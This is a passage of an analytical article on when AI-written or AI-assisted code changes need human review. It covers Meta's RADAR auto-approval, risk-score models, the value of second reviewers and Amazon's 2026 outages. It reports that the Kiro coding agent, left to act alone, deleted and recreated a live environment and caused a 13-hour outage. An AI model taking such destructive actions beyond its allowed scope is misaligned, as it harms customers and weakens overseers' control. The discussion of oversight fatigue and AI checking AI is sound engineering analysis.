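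Changes made by a script that applies a fixed rule to many files, such as replacing an old function name with a new one, skip both the score and the AI review once people have approved the script. This makes sense for mechanical edits, although a rule that works in nearly every file may still be wrong in one. Changes submitted under a person's name face a stricter default. Only the lowest 5% by score can go ahead before a human review, and those that pass further checks need no human review at all. This rule would presumably also cover a developer who gets code from an agent and submits it personally, so the same code could face a different threshold depending on whose account submitted it.

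Each part of Meta can also set its own thresholds. One organisation has relaxed the Diff Risk Score limit for automated changes so much that it effectively relies on the AI review instead.

### What RADAR's safety figures show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them (62%) when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The landed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate.

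Meta built RADAR to pick out changes that were unlikely to cause trouble, so those changes would have caused fewer incidents under any kind of review. These figures therefore don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. The 2024 test gives an idea of how strong the effect of selection can be. The half of changes that the best language model scored as safer caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, and nobody had yet used that model to decide who should review them. Removing unused code and fixing formatting are also safer than most work.

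To find out what human review adds, Meta could take changes that pass every gate and send a random half of them to people as well. It has the means to do this, since Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, randomly divided 15,794 of the company's riskiest changes between two review procedures. But safe changes rarely cause incidents. If other changes cause incidents at a rate of two in a thousand, a rate one fiftieth as high would be one in 25,000, or about 21 incidents among all the changes that RADAR reviewed. A trial would have to be enormous to detect a difference in incidents, so it would probably have to count smaller defects.

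RADAR's revert and incident rates may also understate the risk of the changes it landed. Adams and colleagues calculated the rates out of all the changes that RADAR *reviewed*, including the 38% it did not land. Some of those presumably went to people, and authors may have abandoned others. A change that never lands can't cause an incident. If every revert and incident came from the changes that RADAR landed, the rates would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be roughly half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate roughly one thirty-first, which would still be a good record.

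A footnote to the incident figure states that experts examined all the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This could mean that, in the experts' opinion, a human reviewer would not have caught any of the faults. That would be an important finding, since it would suggest that skipping human review at Meta did no harm in these cases. But it could also mean only that no human reviewer did catch them, which is obvious for changes that no person read. Even on the first reading, the experts made their judgement knowing how each incident had turned out.

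Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* reads the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%, which is a plausible guess. If Adams and colleagues meant that the speed rose by 330%, changes closed 4.3 times as fast and the time fell by about 77%. Either way, they compared selected, simpler changes with those that people reviewed.

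Meta relaxed a threshold from the lowest 25% of scores to the lowest 50%, which Adams and colleagues say raised the share of changes approved without degrading safety. RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes afterwards, but the paper doesn't give the earlier share or report reverts and incidents separately for the two periods. The claim may well be true, but other teams can't tell from these results how far they can relax their own thresholds.

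### Prime Video's model

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, also freezes changes during live events such as football matches. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for identifying which changes engineers need to look at more closely at those times. Unlike Meta's regression, it uses no information about a change's author or past incidents in the same files. This protects developers' privacy and lets the model score changes to a new project with no history.

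The researchers used data on 2,980 commits, 149 of which they counted as risky because a formal incident report identified the commit as the incident's cause. For each commit, they collected 28 measurements, such as how deeply the code nests its conditions, how many lines the change adds and how many style rules it breaks. They fed these into several prediction methods, including XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For comparison, they also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model, the code, the measurements and six worked examples, and asked it to judge the risk directly. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the average precision and recall over ten rounds of testing.

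| | XGBoost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.788 | 0.779 |
| Precision | 0.926 | 0.157 |
| Commits flagged | 127 | 740 |
| Risky commits caught | 117 | 116 |
| False alarms | 9 | 623 |

The two caught about the same number of risky commits, but a reviewer using Claude's list would have had to read almost six times as many changes. The gap may be narrower today, since Anthropic has released much stronger models since Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025. Still, a team that asks a language model whether a change is risky should test the answers against its own past incidents before relying on them.

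Prime Video's XGBoost model had a precision of 93%, far higher than Meta's best language model, where fewer than 1 in 100 of the changes ranked in the riskiest tenth caused an incident. Part of the difference is that risky commits made up 5% of Prime Video's data but less than 0.2% of Meta's. If Prime Video's model kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on 100,000 changes at Meta, 200 of them dangerous, it would flag about 160 dangerous changes and 330 safe ones. Its precision would fall to about a third solely because dangerous changes are rarer at Meta.

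The test may also have been too easy, because Kurup and colleagues divided the commits into ten groups at random, so the model could learn from later commits when it judged earlier ones. Two risky commits from the same piece of work could also have been split between the training and test data. Abreu and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing only on later changes. On 22,300 commits from open-source Apache projects, XGBoost's recall was 0.875 but its precision fell to 0.689. Amazon had not yet used the model on live events, and the next step was to run it in the background and compare its predictions with what happened.

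Kurup and colleagues also tested which measurements mattered. A model that used only the structure of the code, such as its length and branching, had an F1-score of 0.809. One that used only the size of the change, such as the lines added and deleted, scored 0.565. A ten-line edit to a complex function may therefore deserve more attention than 300 new lines of simple code, and a rule that lets small changes through unread could miss risky edits.

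Meta's regression seems to contradict this, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the amount of code predicted incidents there and complexity added nothing. Complexity and length were almost perfectly correlated in Meta's files (0.96), so adding one to a model that already includes the other improves its predictions little. Prime Video's structural measurements also include file length. Mockus and colleagues define code volume in one place as the lines changed and in another as the total length of the changed files. If the second definition is correct, both companies found that long, complicated files are risky to edit.

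### Showing reviewers where the risk is

A risk score shows a reviewer that a change may be dangerous but not what to look for, so Meta's review page also lists reasons and recommended actions. For one change, the reasons were that the test plan was only two characters long and that files in the same folder had caused incidents before. The recommended action was to add a second reviewer.

Such reasons need care because a factor that predicts incidents may not cause them. Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause an incident, presumably because engineers ask for extra reviewers when they already suspect trouble. They decided they could not deploy a model that seemed to imply that developers could reduce risk by using fewer reviewers. Because many of the factors overlap, they could choose a set that led to sensible advice and predicted incidents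 about as well.

Liu and colleagues tried to show reviewers which lines to inspect. When a language model scores a change, it gives some parts of the text more weight than others. The researchers added up these weights for each block of neighbouring changed lines and highlighted the blocks with the highest totals. To test the highlights, they took changes that had caused outages and asked engineers to mark the lines responsible.

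| Highlighted | Outages where the highlight included a responsible line | Share of the change highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lines | 30.76% | 7.6% |
| Top block | 30.76% | 15.37% |
| Top two blocks | 53.85% | 26.28% |
| Top file | 50% | 41.9% |

Liu and colleagues thought two blocks were the best compromise, since single lines are hard to understand out of context. Highlighting a quarter of the lines at random would include a single faulty line about a quarter of the time, so the method did roughly twice as well as chance. The researchers don't give the number of outages, but nearly all of their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 26. If that was the total, the highlights worked in 14 cases, and the true success rate could be from about 35% to 71%.

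Every change in this test had caused an outage. In daily use, nearly all the highlighted changes will be harmless, and on those the highlights can only waste time or cause needless worry. That may be one reason engineers responded poorly when Liu and colleagues added highlights to Meta's review tool. Of the 55 responses from engineers, 48 were negative, but people who dislike a feature are more likely to send feedback, so this isn't a measure of general opinion. People complained about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. The weights also don't show whether a block raised or lowered the predicted risk, so a block may be highlighted because it made the change look safer to the model.

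The study didn't measure whether highlights helped anyone find a fault or prevented any incidents. There is also a risk that reviewers will read only the highlighted quarter, which left out the lines responsible for nearly half of the outages tested.

### Rare failures, new agents and missing records

Critics of skipping human review can argue that a good average record is weak evidence that disasters are rare. Adams and colleagues don't report how severe RADAR's incidents were. Even if none of the 535,290 changes had caused a truly severe incident, the data would still be statistically compatible with a rate of up to about one in 178,000. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviewed changes a day, that rate would mean about one severe failure a week.

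A risk score trained on ordinary incidents is based on few disasters or none, so it shouldn't be the only way to decide which changes a person reads. The areas where a disaster could happen need a separate rule based on reach. There is still good reason not to have people read every change. A human reader could hardly have foreseen some of these failures either, such as Microsoft's Exchange Online outage, and reading every routine change would leave people less time for the dangerous ones.

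A second worry is that the models are trained on past data while coding agents keep changing. Meta trained the 2024 Diff Risk Score on changes made between January 2022 and May 2023, before coding agents wrote much of its code. Abreu and colleagues warn that the score's accuracy may decline and that it will need retraining. The 60-day record has the same problem. If Meta replaces the language model behind a runbook, the old model's clean record is poor evidence about the new one, and Adams and colleagues don't mention restarting the count.

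Kurup and colleagues expect their measurements to work on AI-written code, because complicated code is complicated whoever wrote it. They didn't test this, but it is a reasonable assumption for measurements of the code itself. It is less convincing for some of the factors in Meta's regression, such as how many changes the author has landed before, because an agent may have landed thousands without learning anything from them.

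Thresholds based on percentiles can also hide a general rise in risk. There is always a safest 50%, even if every change has become twice as risky. Mockus and colleagues set their limit by scoring three to six months of past changes and finding the score that would have held back the desired share. If a company repeats this regularly while its code gets riskier, the limit will rise too, and the same share of changes will pass. The company therefore needs to track the number of incidents among unread changes as well as the share it lets through.

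Meta can retrain its models and pause automation for any use that triggers an incident. A random audit would be a useful addition. If people read 1% of the changes that RADAR would have approved, they would read at most 250 a day at peak volume. They would see few of the changes that would cause incidents, but they would notice if ordinary mistakes became more common after a new model came into use.

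The third objection is that the records all these models learn from miss harm that never became a formal incident. Kurup and colleagues note that many faulty changes never lead to an incident report, and Adams and colleagues say that teams may fix a fault without recording an incident. If the shop charges some customers a few pence too much for a year and nobody complains, the change that caused it counts as safe, and the model learns that similar changes are safe.

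Meta has better records than most because its engineers investigate each incident and name the change that triggered it, whereas most researchers guess the cause from later bug fixes. Meta also has hundreds of thousands of changes to learn from. But a company that makes 500 changes a year would have only one incident a year at Meta's rate of two per thousand. It could never train its own model, and it would have little evidence that somebody else's model suited its code.

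Skipping review also means that fewer colleagues get to know the code, a loss that wouldn't appear in incident reports. Adams and colleagues say, based on a network analysis, that this loss has been acceptable so far because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They don't present the analysis, and they add that this may change as RADAR takes on more.

### Where to draw the line

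Whether a change is worth reading depends on four things: the chance *p* that it causes an incident, the share *d* of such faults that a reader would catch, the cost *L* of an incident and the cost *c* of the review. On these terms alone, a review pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and catches one dangerous fault in five. In the earlier example, a flagged change has a 1.2% chance of causing an incident, so reviewing it is worthwhile if the team would lose more than about 100 hours of work, or the equivalent, to an incident. An unflagged change has a 0.089% chance, which raises the threshold to about 1,400 hours. A team that typically loses 500 hours to an incident should therefore review the flagged changes and could let the rest through. If it could lose 5,000 hours, it should review everything.

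The one-in-five figure is an assumption that none of the studies of risk scores measured. The formula also leaves out the value of sharing knowledge. But it shows why no single threshold suits every part of a system. The cost of an incident in two parts of the same shop can differ by far more than the 13.5-fold difference in risk between flagged and unflagged changes.

A small team can apply the same reasoning with a few written rules. For the shop, they might look like this:

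| Agent's change | Chance of a fault | Harm if wrong | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a function that nothing calls | Low | Small | Nobody, if the tests pass |
| Change how prices appear | Low | Large, because partner sites copy them | A developer who knows the product feed |
| Rewrite a report that three employees use | High | Small | One of the three, by comparing the figures |
| Change the refund rule | High | Large | A developer and someone who knows the policy |

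A score alone would give the wrong result for the second row. The first row also depends on the analysis that found no callers, so the shop should exclude functions that outside programs might call.

The backup company Rewind lets AI approve some pull requests. Its *Review is the bottleneck now* describes separate AI reviewers for areas such as database changes and the correctness of backups, each of which runs only on relevant changes. All of them work from the same question: "If this is wrong in production, what user-facing behavior breaks?" This question is sensible because it directs attention to harm instead of style, and a person could also use it to decide whether to read a change.

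All these models score program code, so a team that publishes web pages has to rely on rules. The shop could let its content agent correct spelling on existing pages without an editor if a program confirms that no number, date, link or product name has changed. Any edit that changes one of those, or that mentions health, safety or customers' rights, would go to a person. These checks would still miss some harmful edits, such as deleting "not" from "not suitable for children under three", so the rule would also have to limit spelling corrections to single words and forbid deletions.

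## What a second approval adds

Some teams require two approvals for changes where a mistake would be serious. Under the shop's rules above, for example, a new refund rule goes to a developer and to someone who knows the refund policy. The second reviewer takes about as long as the first but usually catches fewer faults, especially if both tend to miss the same things.

### What two reviewers both miss

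Suppose each reviewer misses a fault with probability *q*, and their misses have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss is no guide to whether the other will miss the same fault. A correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a fault is

*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the joint chance if the reviewers are independent, and the second is the chance added by shared blind spots. The formula follows from the definition of correlation for yes-or-no events, in which *r* is the amount by which the joint chance exceeds *q*², divided by *q*(1 − *q*).

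If each reviewer misses 40% of faults, the first catches 60 out of 100. The second then adds the following:

| Correlation | Extra faults the second reviewer catches | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 28 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the value of the second approval. The first reading catches 60% of faults and the second only another 12%, so the incident a change could cause has to be five times as damaging to justify the second reading as to justify the first.

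Reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same defects, because some are hard for everyone to find. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one task and 75% in another. Two people working separately at those rates would both miss about 45% of the defects across the two tasks. If the defects were equally hard, they would both miss about 34%. That difference implies a correlation of about 0.46 between their misses. Those were the hardest and easiest tasks, so difficulty alone would produce a lower correlation across all the tasks. But colleagues who read the same description and diff also share assumptions, which raises the correlation. For two members of one team, 0.5 is a reasonable guess.

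More approvals don't help catch a fault that none of the reviewers could recognise. Suppose 20 of the 100 faults involve things the shop's developers know nothing about, such as a partner site that rejects prices without pence. Each developer misses all 20 and a quarter of the other 80, again 40 in total. Two developers together miss 25, three miss about 21, and ten still miss 20.

The second reader could instead be somebody who works with the partner sites and can recognise half of those 20 faults. Even if this person also misses a quarter of the faults they could recognise, the pair misses 17 or 18, fewer than the ten developers miss. The second reader should therefore know something the first does not, as the subject expert does in GOV.UK's fact check.

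A second approval can also make both reviewers less careful, since each may count on the other. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers who each miss more than about 52% of faults will together miss more than one reviewer who misses 40%. It would help to hide the first approval until the second reviewer has finished, and to ask each of them a different question. For the refund rule, the developer could check what the code does with a partial refund while the other reviewer checks whether the policy allows one.

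### Evidence on the number of reviewers

*Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) simulates a software project with one to ten people inspecting each piece of code. Two to four inspectors gave the best result once the researchers took effort and time into account. Beyond seven, extra inspectors found hardly any defects that the others had missed. This result depends on what the researchers assumed about how much inspectors' findings overlap, so it supports the arithmetic less than data from real reviews would.

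Records of real changes conflict on whether extra reviewers reduce defects. According to *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019), Bavota and Russo found that changes with few reviewers were more likely to introduce defects. Meta's data show the opposite, presumably because engineers there asked for extra reviewers when they suspected trouble. In other projects, changes with few reviewers may come from neglected parts of the code, which would make extra reviewers look more useful than they are. Neither result shows what would happen if a team added a second reviewer and changed nothing else.

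The evidence for choosing the right reviewer is somewhat better. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) summarises work by Porter and colleagues, who found that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects a review caught. Varying the review process made almost no difference. They studied formal inspections, which were slower and more thorough than most pull request reviews.

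*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews in which developers of Google's Chromium OS identified a security defect with 374 in which they missed one. Reviewers were more likely to find the defect when the review took longer and when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work. They were less likely to find it when the change covered more directories or when the reviewer had done more reviews in total.

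The last result is surprising if people get better at reviewing with practice. The researchers recommend balancing the load to avoid fatigue, but the busiest reviewers may also get the hardest changes. The benefit of mutual reviewing also complicates the advice to find a different sort of reader. A stranger brings different knowledge but may not know the author's habits well enough to notice when something is odd. A sensible pair would be one close colleague and one person who works on a part of the system that the change affects.

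### Code owners and approval boards

Requiring a code owner's approval is a common way to bring in an expert reviewer automatically. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* also cites research by Thongtanunam and colleagues linking greater participation and expertise in review to fewer defects. This supports code owner rules only indirectly, because a CODEOWNERS file lists the people someone once assigned to a folder, and some of them may not have worked in that folder for years. A team can check its own file by counting how many listed owners have edited or reviewed files in the folder in the past year.

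The owner's approval adds most when the first reviewer comes from a different team. If both reviewers work on the shop's catalogue code, they probably understand it the same way, and the owner of the product feed still hasn't seen the change.

In some companies, a change advisory board from outside the team must also approve releases, often at a regular meeting. The best-known evidence on such boards comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board released changes less often, took longer to release them and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes were no less likely to fail. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process at all, performed better overall.

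Forsgren and colleagues surveyed people about their own teams, so they measured associations. If a company created its board after a series of bad failures, the board could have reduced the failure rate to an average level and still appear useless. Respondents also chose their failure rate from broad bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 12% to 6% would not have changed a team's answer. The surveys took place before coding agents wrote much code.

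The finding is still plausible. Board members may know about other teams' plans, which a code reviewer usually doesn't, but they typically decide from a summary and have no time to read the code. They could notice that two teams plan to change the checkout in the same week, but would probably miss that a cached price outlasts a flash sale. Waiting for a meeting can also lead a team to combine many changes into one release, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure.

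### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon in 2026 is the most prominent recent case of a company adding approvals after failures, though Amazon and the press disagree about what the company required.

On 2 March, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives reported figures of about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, a second outage kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for nearly six hours. It reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week.

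Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that an earlier version of the document named AI-assisted changes as a factor and that the reference had been removed before the meeting.

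The Financial Times also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had set out a sign-off rule in the note, but copies of the article word the rule differently. In one, junior and mid-level engineers "require" more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. In another, which SoylentNews (2026) reposted, they "will now require" it, which implies the rule is new. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the new rule as fact.

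In its own statement, Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, also reports the company's denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the underlying cause was unrelated to AI and that its own systems let the error spread too far.

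Amazon does seem to have added other approvals. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The reported requirements covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. Amazon could therefore truthfully deny having an AI-specific rule and still require a second reviewer for many AI-assisted changes.

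### Whether another approval would have prevented the outages

The two March outages with reported causes would have needed different remedies. NDTV says that Q, Amazon's AI assistant, helped cause the wrong delivery times on 2 March, so this is probably the outdated wiki incident. A second engineer who consulted the same wiki would have approved the same mistake, so the correlation in the formula would be close to 1. An engineer who knew how the system currently worked might have stopped it, especially if the change description had named the wiki page and the date of its last update.

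Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, mocks Amazon's distinction between bad advice from an AI tool and bad code from one. The distinction makes little difference to customers, but it affects which changes a review rule covers. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered this change if, as Amazon says, a person wrote it, while a rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer mentioned asking the tool for advice.

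According to internal documents that NDTV describes, a change went live on 5 March without the formal documentation and approval process. Requiring two approvals instead of one does not help when a change skips approval altogether; the remedy is a deployment system that blocks unapproved changes.

A smaller incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is the clearest argument for a second reader. In December 2025, engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes on its own, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. The Financial Times reports that this interrupted customers' access to a cost calculator for 13 hours. According to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, employees said that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, contrary to normal practice.

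Amazon attributes the incident to misconfigured access controls, a problem it says can occur with any developer tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A quick second look can catch this kind of fault, since a colleague who saw a plan to delete a live environment would very likely have objected. Restricting the tool's permissions would also have prevented the incident, without relying on anyone's attention.

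If the March reset ran for its planned 90 days, it ended in June. Amazon doesn't appear to have published incident counts from before and after it, so outsiders can't tell whether the second reviewer helped. Even a fall in incidents would be hard to attribute to the second reviewer, because Amazon introduced the approvals, the documentation and the automated checks together, and incidents usually fall after an exceptionally bad week anyway.

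### Senior engineers as second readers

Other companies may want to copy the reported rule, whatever Amazon actually required. Its main attraction is that senior engineers often know things about the live system that don't appear in the code. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Spiros Xanthos, who runs the software company Resolve AI, says experienced developers learn how a system behaves in production, including its links to databases and outside services, while models look mainly at the code. If he is right, a senior engineer will miss fewer faults than the agent or a junior colleague would, and the faults they miss will be different.

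Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, said in an interview with Fortune (2026) that someone still has to catch the model's mistakes, particularly in regulated industries, and that a company can't excuse itself to a regulator by blaming AI. Approval by a named senior engineer gives the regulator someone to question, although it doesn't by itself make the code safer.

The main objection is the amount of work. A team might have one senior engineer and five others who each submit 44 pull requests a month, as developers at He and colleagues' company did by April 2026. If 90% of these count as AI-assisted, the senior engineer has 198 to sign off. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 50 hours, or nearly a third of a working month. At 2 minutes each, it would take less than 7 hours, but that is probably too little time to review each change properly.

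The staff available for this work may also be shrinking. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) reports that Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025, and quotes an employee who said the workload felt "untenable". Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Sending everything to a few trusted reviewers is risky too, because in the Chromium OS result, those who had done the most reviews were less likely to identify a security defect.

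Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that repeated approval works. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he says that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to hospital nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms. The comparison is reasonable, because nearly all changes are harmless and so nearly all approvals look unnecessary afterwards. But he gives no data on how quickly reviewers get worse.

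Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, logs show which person it acted for, and whoever deployed it remains responsible for what it does. This keeps ownership clear without an approval at every step, but it mostly identifies who is responsible after a failure. Amazon also limits what each agent may do, which does more to prevent failures.

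Brandwine and Vogels disagree less than they seem to, because Brandwine is talking about people who approve an agent's actions all day and Vogels is talking about code where a mistake could have legal or safety consequences. A company could satisfy both by asking senior engineers to review only changes with a large potential reach. If one AI-assisted change in ten qualifies, the engineer in the example above would have about 20 to review each month and could spend half an hour on each, or 10 hours a month.

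Choosing changes by reach also avoids having to decide what counts as AI-assisted. When 90% of changes qualify, the label barely narrows what needs review, and engineers who want to avoid a queue have a reason not to mention their tools. In its reported reset, Amazon chose changes by the system they affected. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) describes revised guidance for the company's software engineers that likewise puts the outcome ahead of the tools they used.

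### AI as the second reader

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read every change. GitHub now lets its own tool's approval count towards the required number, and at Meta a language model's review is one of the checks that can let a change land without human review. Whether an AI reviewer is a good substitute for a second person again depends on how many faults it misses and how many of those the first reviewer also misses.

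If two readers miss faults at different rates, *q*₁ and *q*₂, the chance that both miss one is

*q*₁*q*₂ + *r* × √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Suppose a person misses 40% of faults and an AI reviewer misses 60%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 24%, which is better than the 28% missed by two people who each miss 40% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5. If the AI reviewer's misses have that same correlation with the person's, the pair misses 36%, only slightly less than the person alone. A fairly poor reviewer can therefore be useful if it tends to miss different faults from the first reviewer.

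The figures for the AI reviewer are invented, and researchers have so far mostly measured other things. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset that had review comments. Its main comparison uses the 2,456 on which reviewers had commented without formally approving the change or asking for revisions, because that group included all the pull requests with comments only from automated tools.

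| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automated reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Both | 999 | 63.3% | 18.6% | 18.1% |

The last row combines three groups that the researchers reported separately. Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from pull requests that were still open. Excluding them, projects merged 56% of pull requests with only automated comments and 76% of those with only human comments.

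Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from merge rates that automated reviewers can't effectively replace people. That may be true, but merge rates are weak evidence for it. If 30 of 100 changes are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything has a merge rate of 100%, and one who stops exactly the faulty changes has a rate of 70%. A low rate could mean that the reviewer gave useless feedback or that it caught many faults.

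The two groups of changes probably also differed before anyone reviewed them. A maintainer who wants a feature is more likely to discuss it, and a change that interests nobody may get only an automatic comment before someone closes it. The researchers classified each change by who had written comments, so the "only automated" group could include changes that a person read and approved without commenting. They acknowledge that the association doesn't prove causation.

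To explain the lower merge rate, Chowdhury and colleagues looked at the 98 changes that projects had closed after only automated reviewers had commented. They counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords for problems such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. On 59 of the 98 changes, no more than 30% of the comments met this test. But the researchers did not make the same count for merged changes or for human comments, so we can't tell whether the closed changes had unusually poor feedback. The count could also miss useful comments that contain none of the keywords, such as "this should be 14 days".

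Many of the reviewers in this part of the study were not general AI reviewers. GitHub's security scanner commented on 36 of the 98 changes, more than any other tool, and Copilot commented on 24. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend using automated reviewers for narrow checks such as security and style. Their example of a precise specialised tool had a perfect score, but it reviewed only one of the 98 changes. The advice is still sensible because a narrow check is easier to test and gives people fewer comments to sort through.

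Chowdhury and colleagues also cite an earlier large study in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI tools' comments. How often developers act on comments is a better measure than merging because it concerns the comments themselves. However, some of the ignored comments may have been correct, and a tool that comments on everything can still catch an important fault even if developers act on few of its comments.

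An AI review can affect where a human reviewer looks for problems. In a 2024 experiment, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues asked 29 experts to review programs, sometimes starting from a review written by a language model. The experts considered most of the model's points valid, and they tended to concentrate on the places it had mentioned instead of searching the rest of the code. With the model's review, they found more minor issues, but the number of serious issues they found did not increase. They also saved no time and felt no more confident in their reviews.

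This result does not necessarily contradict Spadini and colleagues' experiment, in which an existing comment did not make people overlook other kinds of bug. Spadini's participants saw a comment about one bug, whereas Tufano's saw a full review, which can look like a complete list. Tufano and colleagues also did not report that people found fewer serious issues. The AI review changed where the experts looked, but it did not help them find more serious issues, which is the main benefit of a second reader.

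Language models have improved a lot since that experiment, so its results are a poor guide to the quality of AI comments today. Anthropic's reviewing tool, for example, found the Claude Code bug only with the newer of two models. The effect on people's attention may persist. Better comments could even strengthen it, because someone who has seen a tool give good advice for months has less reason to look beyond what it flags. The person's misses would then correlate more with the tool's as the tool improved.

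Having one AI system check another's work creates a similar problem. Chowdhury and colleagues note that automated reviewers often check code from the same provider's coding agent. If the agent misunderstood the shop's request, a reviewer based on the same model may well misunderstand it in the same way. A different provider's model is a better choice, but models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so they may still miss the same errors.

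A team can estimate the correlation from its own history. It could run the AI reviewer on 50 past changes that caused known faults, each as it stood before approval, and count how many of the faults the tool points out. People missed all 50, so the count measures what the tool would have added. If it finds 5, it catches a tenth of what people miss. The team should also run the tool on 50 harmless changes, because people will soon stop reading its comments if it raises ten objections to each one.

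The human reviewer should finish reading the change before opening the AI reviewer's comments. The AI reviewer can then do what the person couldn't, such as searching every other repository for code that reads the shop's stored prices.

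## What previews and limited releases show that reading cannot

Two people reading the same diff can easily miss the same fault. A team that runs the change, first on a private copy and then for a small share of users, gets evidence that neither reader had. The approver can ask for some of this evidence before deciding.

### Preview sites and image comparison

A preview site is a temporary working copy of the site that includes the proposed change. Many teams build one automatically for each pull request. It reveals some faults that are hard to spot in a diff, such as a long product name that pushes the "Buy" button off a phone's screen. The approver can also use it to test the change. In the shop example, once somebody had corrected the cache's units, an approver could rename a product in the preview, reload its page and see the old name.

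An approver who opened the page without renaming anything would have noticed nothing wrong. A preview also tends to have few products, one visitor and different settings from the live site, so it is poor evidence of how the site will behave under load. The approver needs a link to a preview of the exact version awaiting approval, and a short list of things to try.

An image comparison program takes screenshots of chosen pages before and after a change and highlights the pixels that differ. It is good at finding changes to pages that nobody meant to alter, for example when an agent adjusts the returns page's spacing in a style file that the checkout also uses. It can't find a `noindex` tag or an outdated price in structured data, because neither affects how the page looks.

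Teams often set these programs to ignore small differences, since adverts and animations would otherwise cause constant false alarms. If a picture measures 1,280 by 2,000 pixels and the program ignores differences of up to 0.1%, up to 2,560 pixels can change unnoticed. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" probably alters only a few hundred. The approver should ask which pages the program compared and how much difference it ignored. The approver should also check whether the agent replaced the reference pictures, because a page always matches a reference made from itself.

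### Tests on copied data

Running a change on a copy of the live database can expose faults that invented test data would not, because developers usually invent tidy records. Live data includes oddities such as a product with a 150-character name or a ten-year-old order with no postcode. The run also shows the approver how many records the change affects. If an agent's script should correct 312 orders but alters 31,200, the approver has reason enough to refuse it. Seeing a few altered records in full helps the approver catch a script that changes the right orders in the wrong way.

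The copy includes customers' personal details. The shop should remove or disguise them, though this may also remove the unusual values that cause problems. The team must also disconnect the copy from outside services. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that artificial traffic on a billing system could cause card providers to charge real customers.

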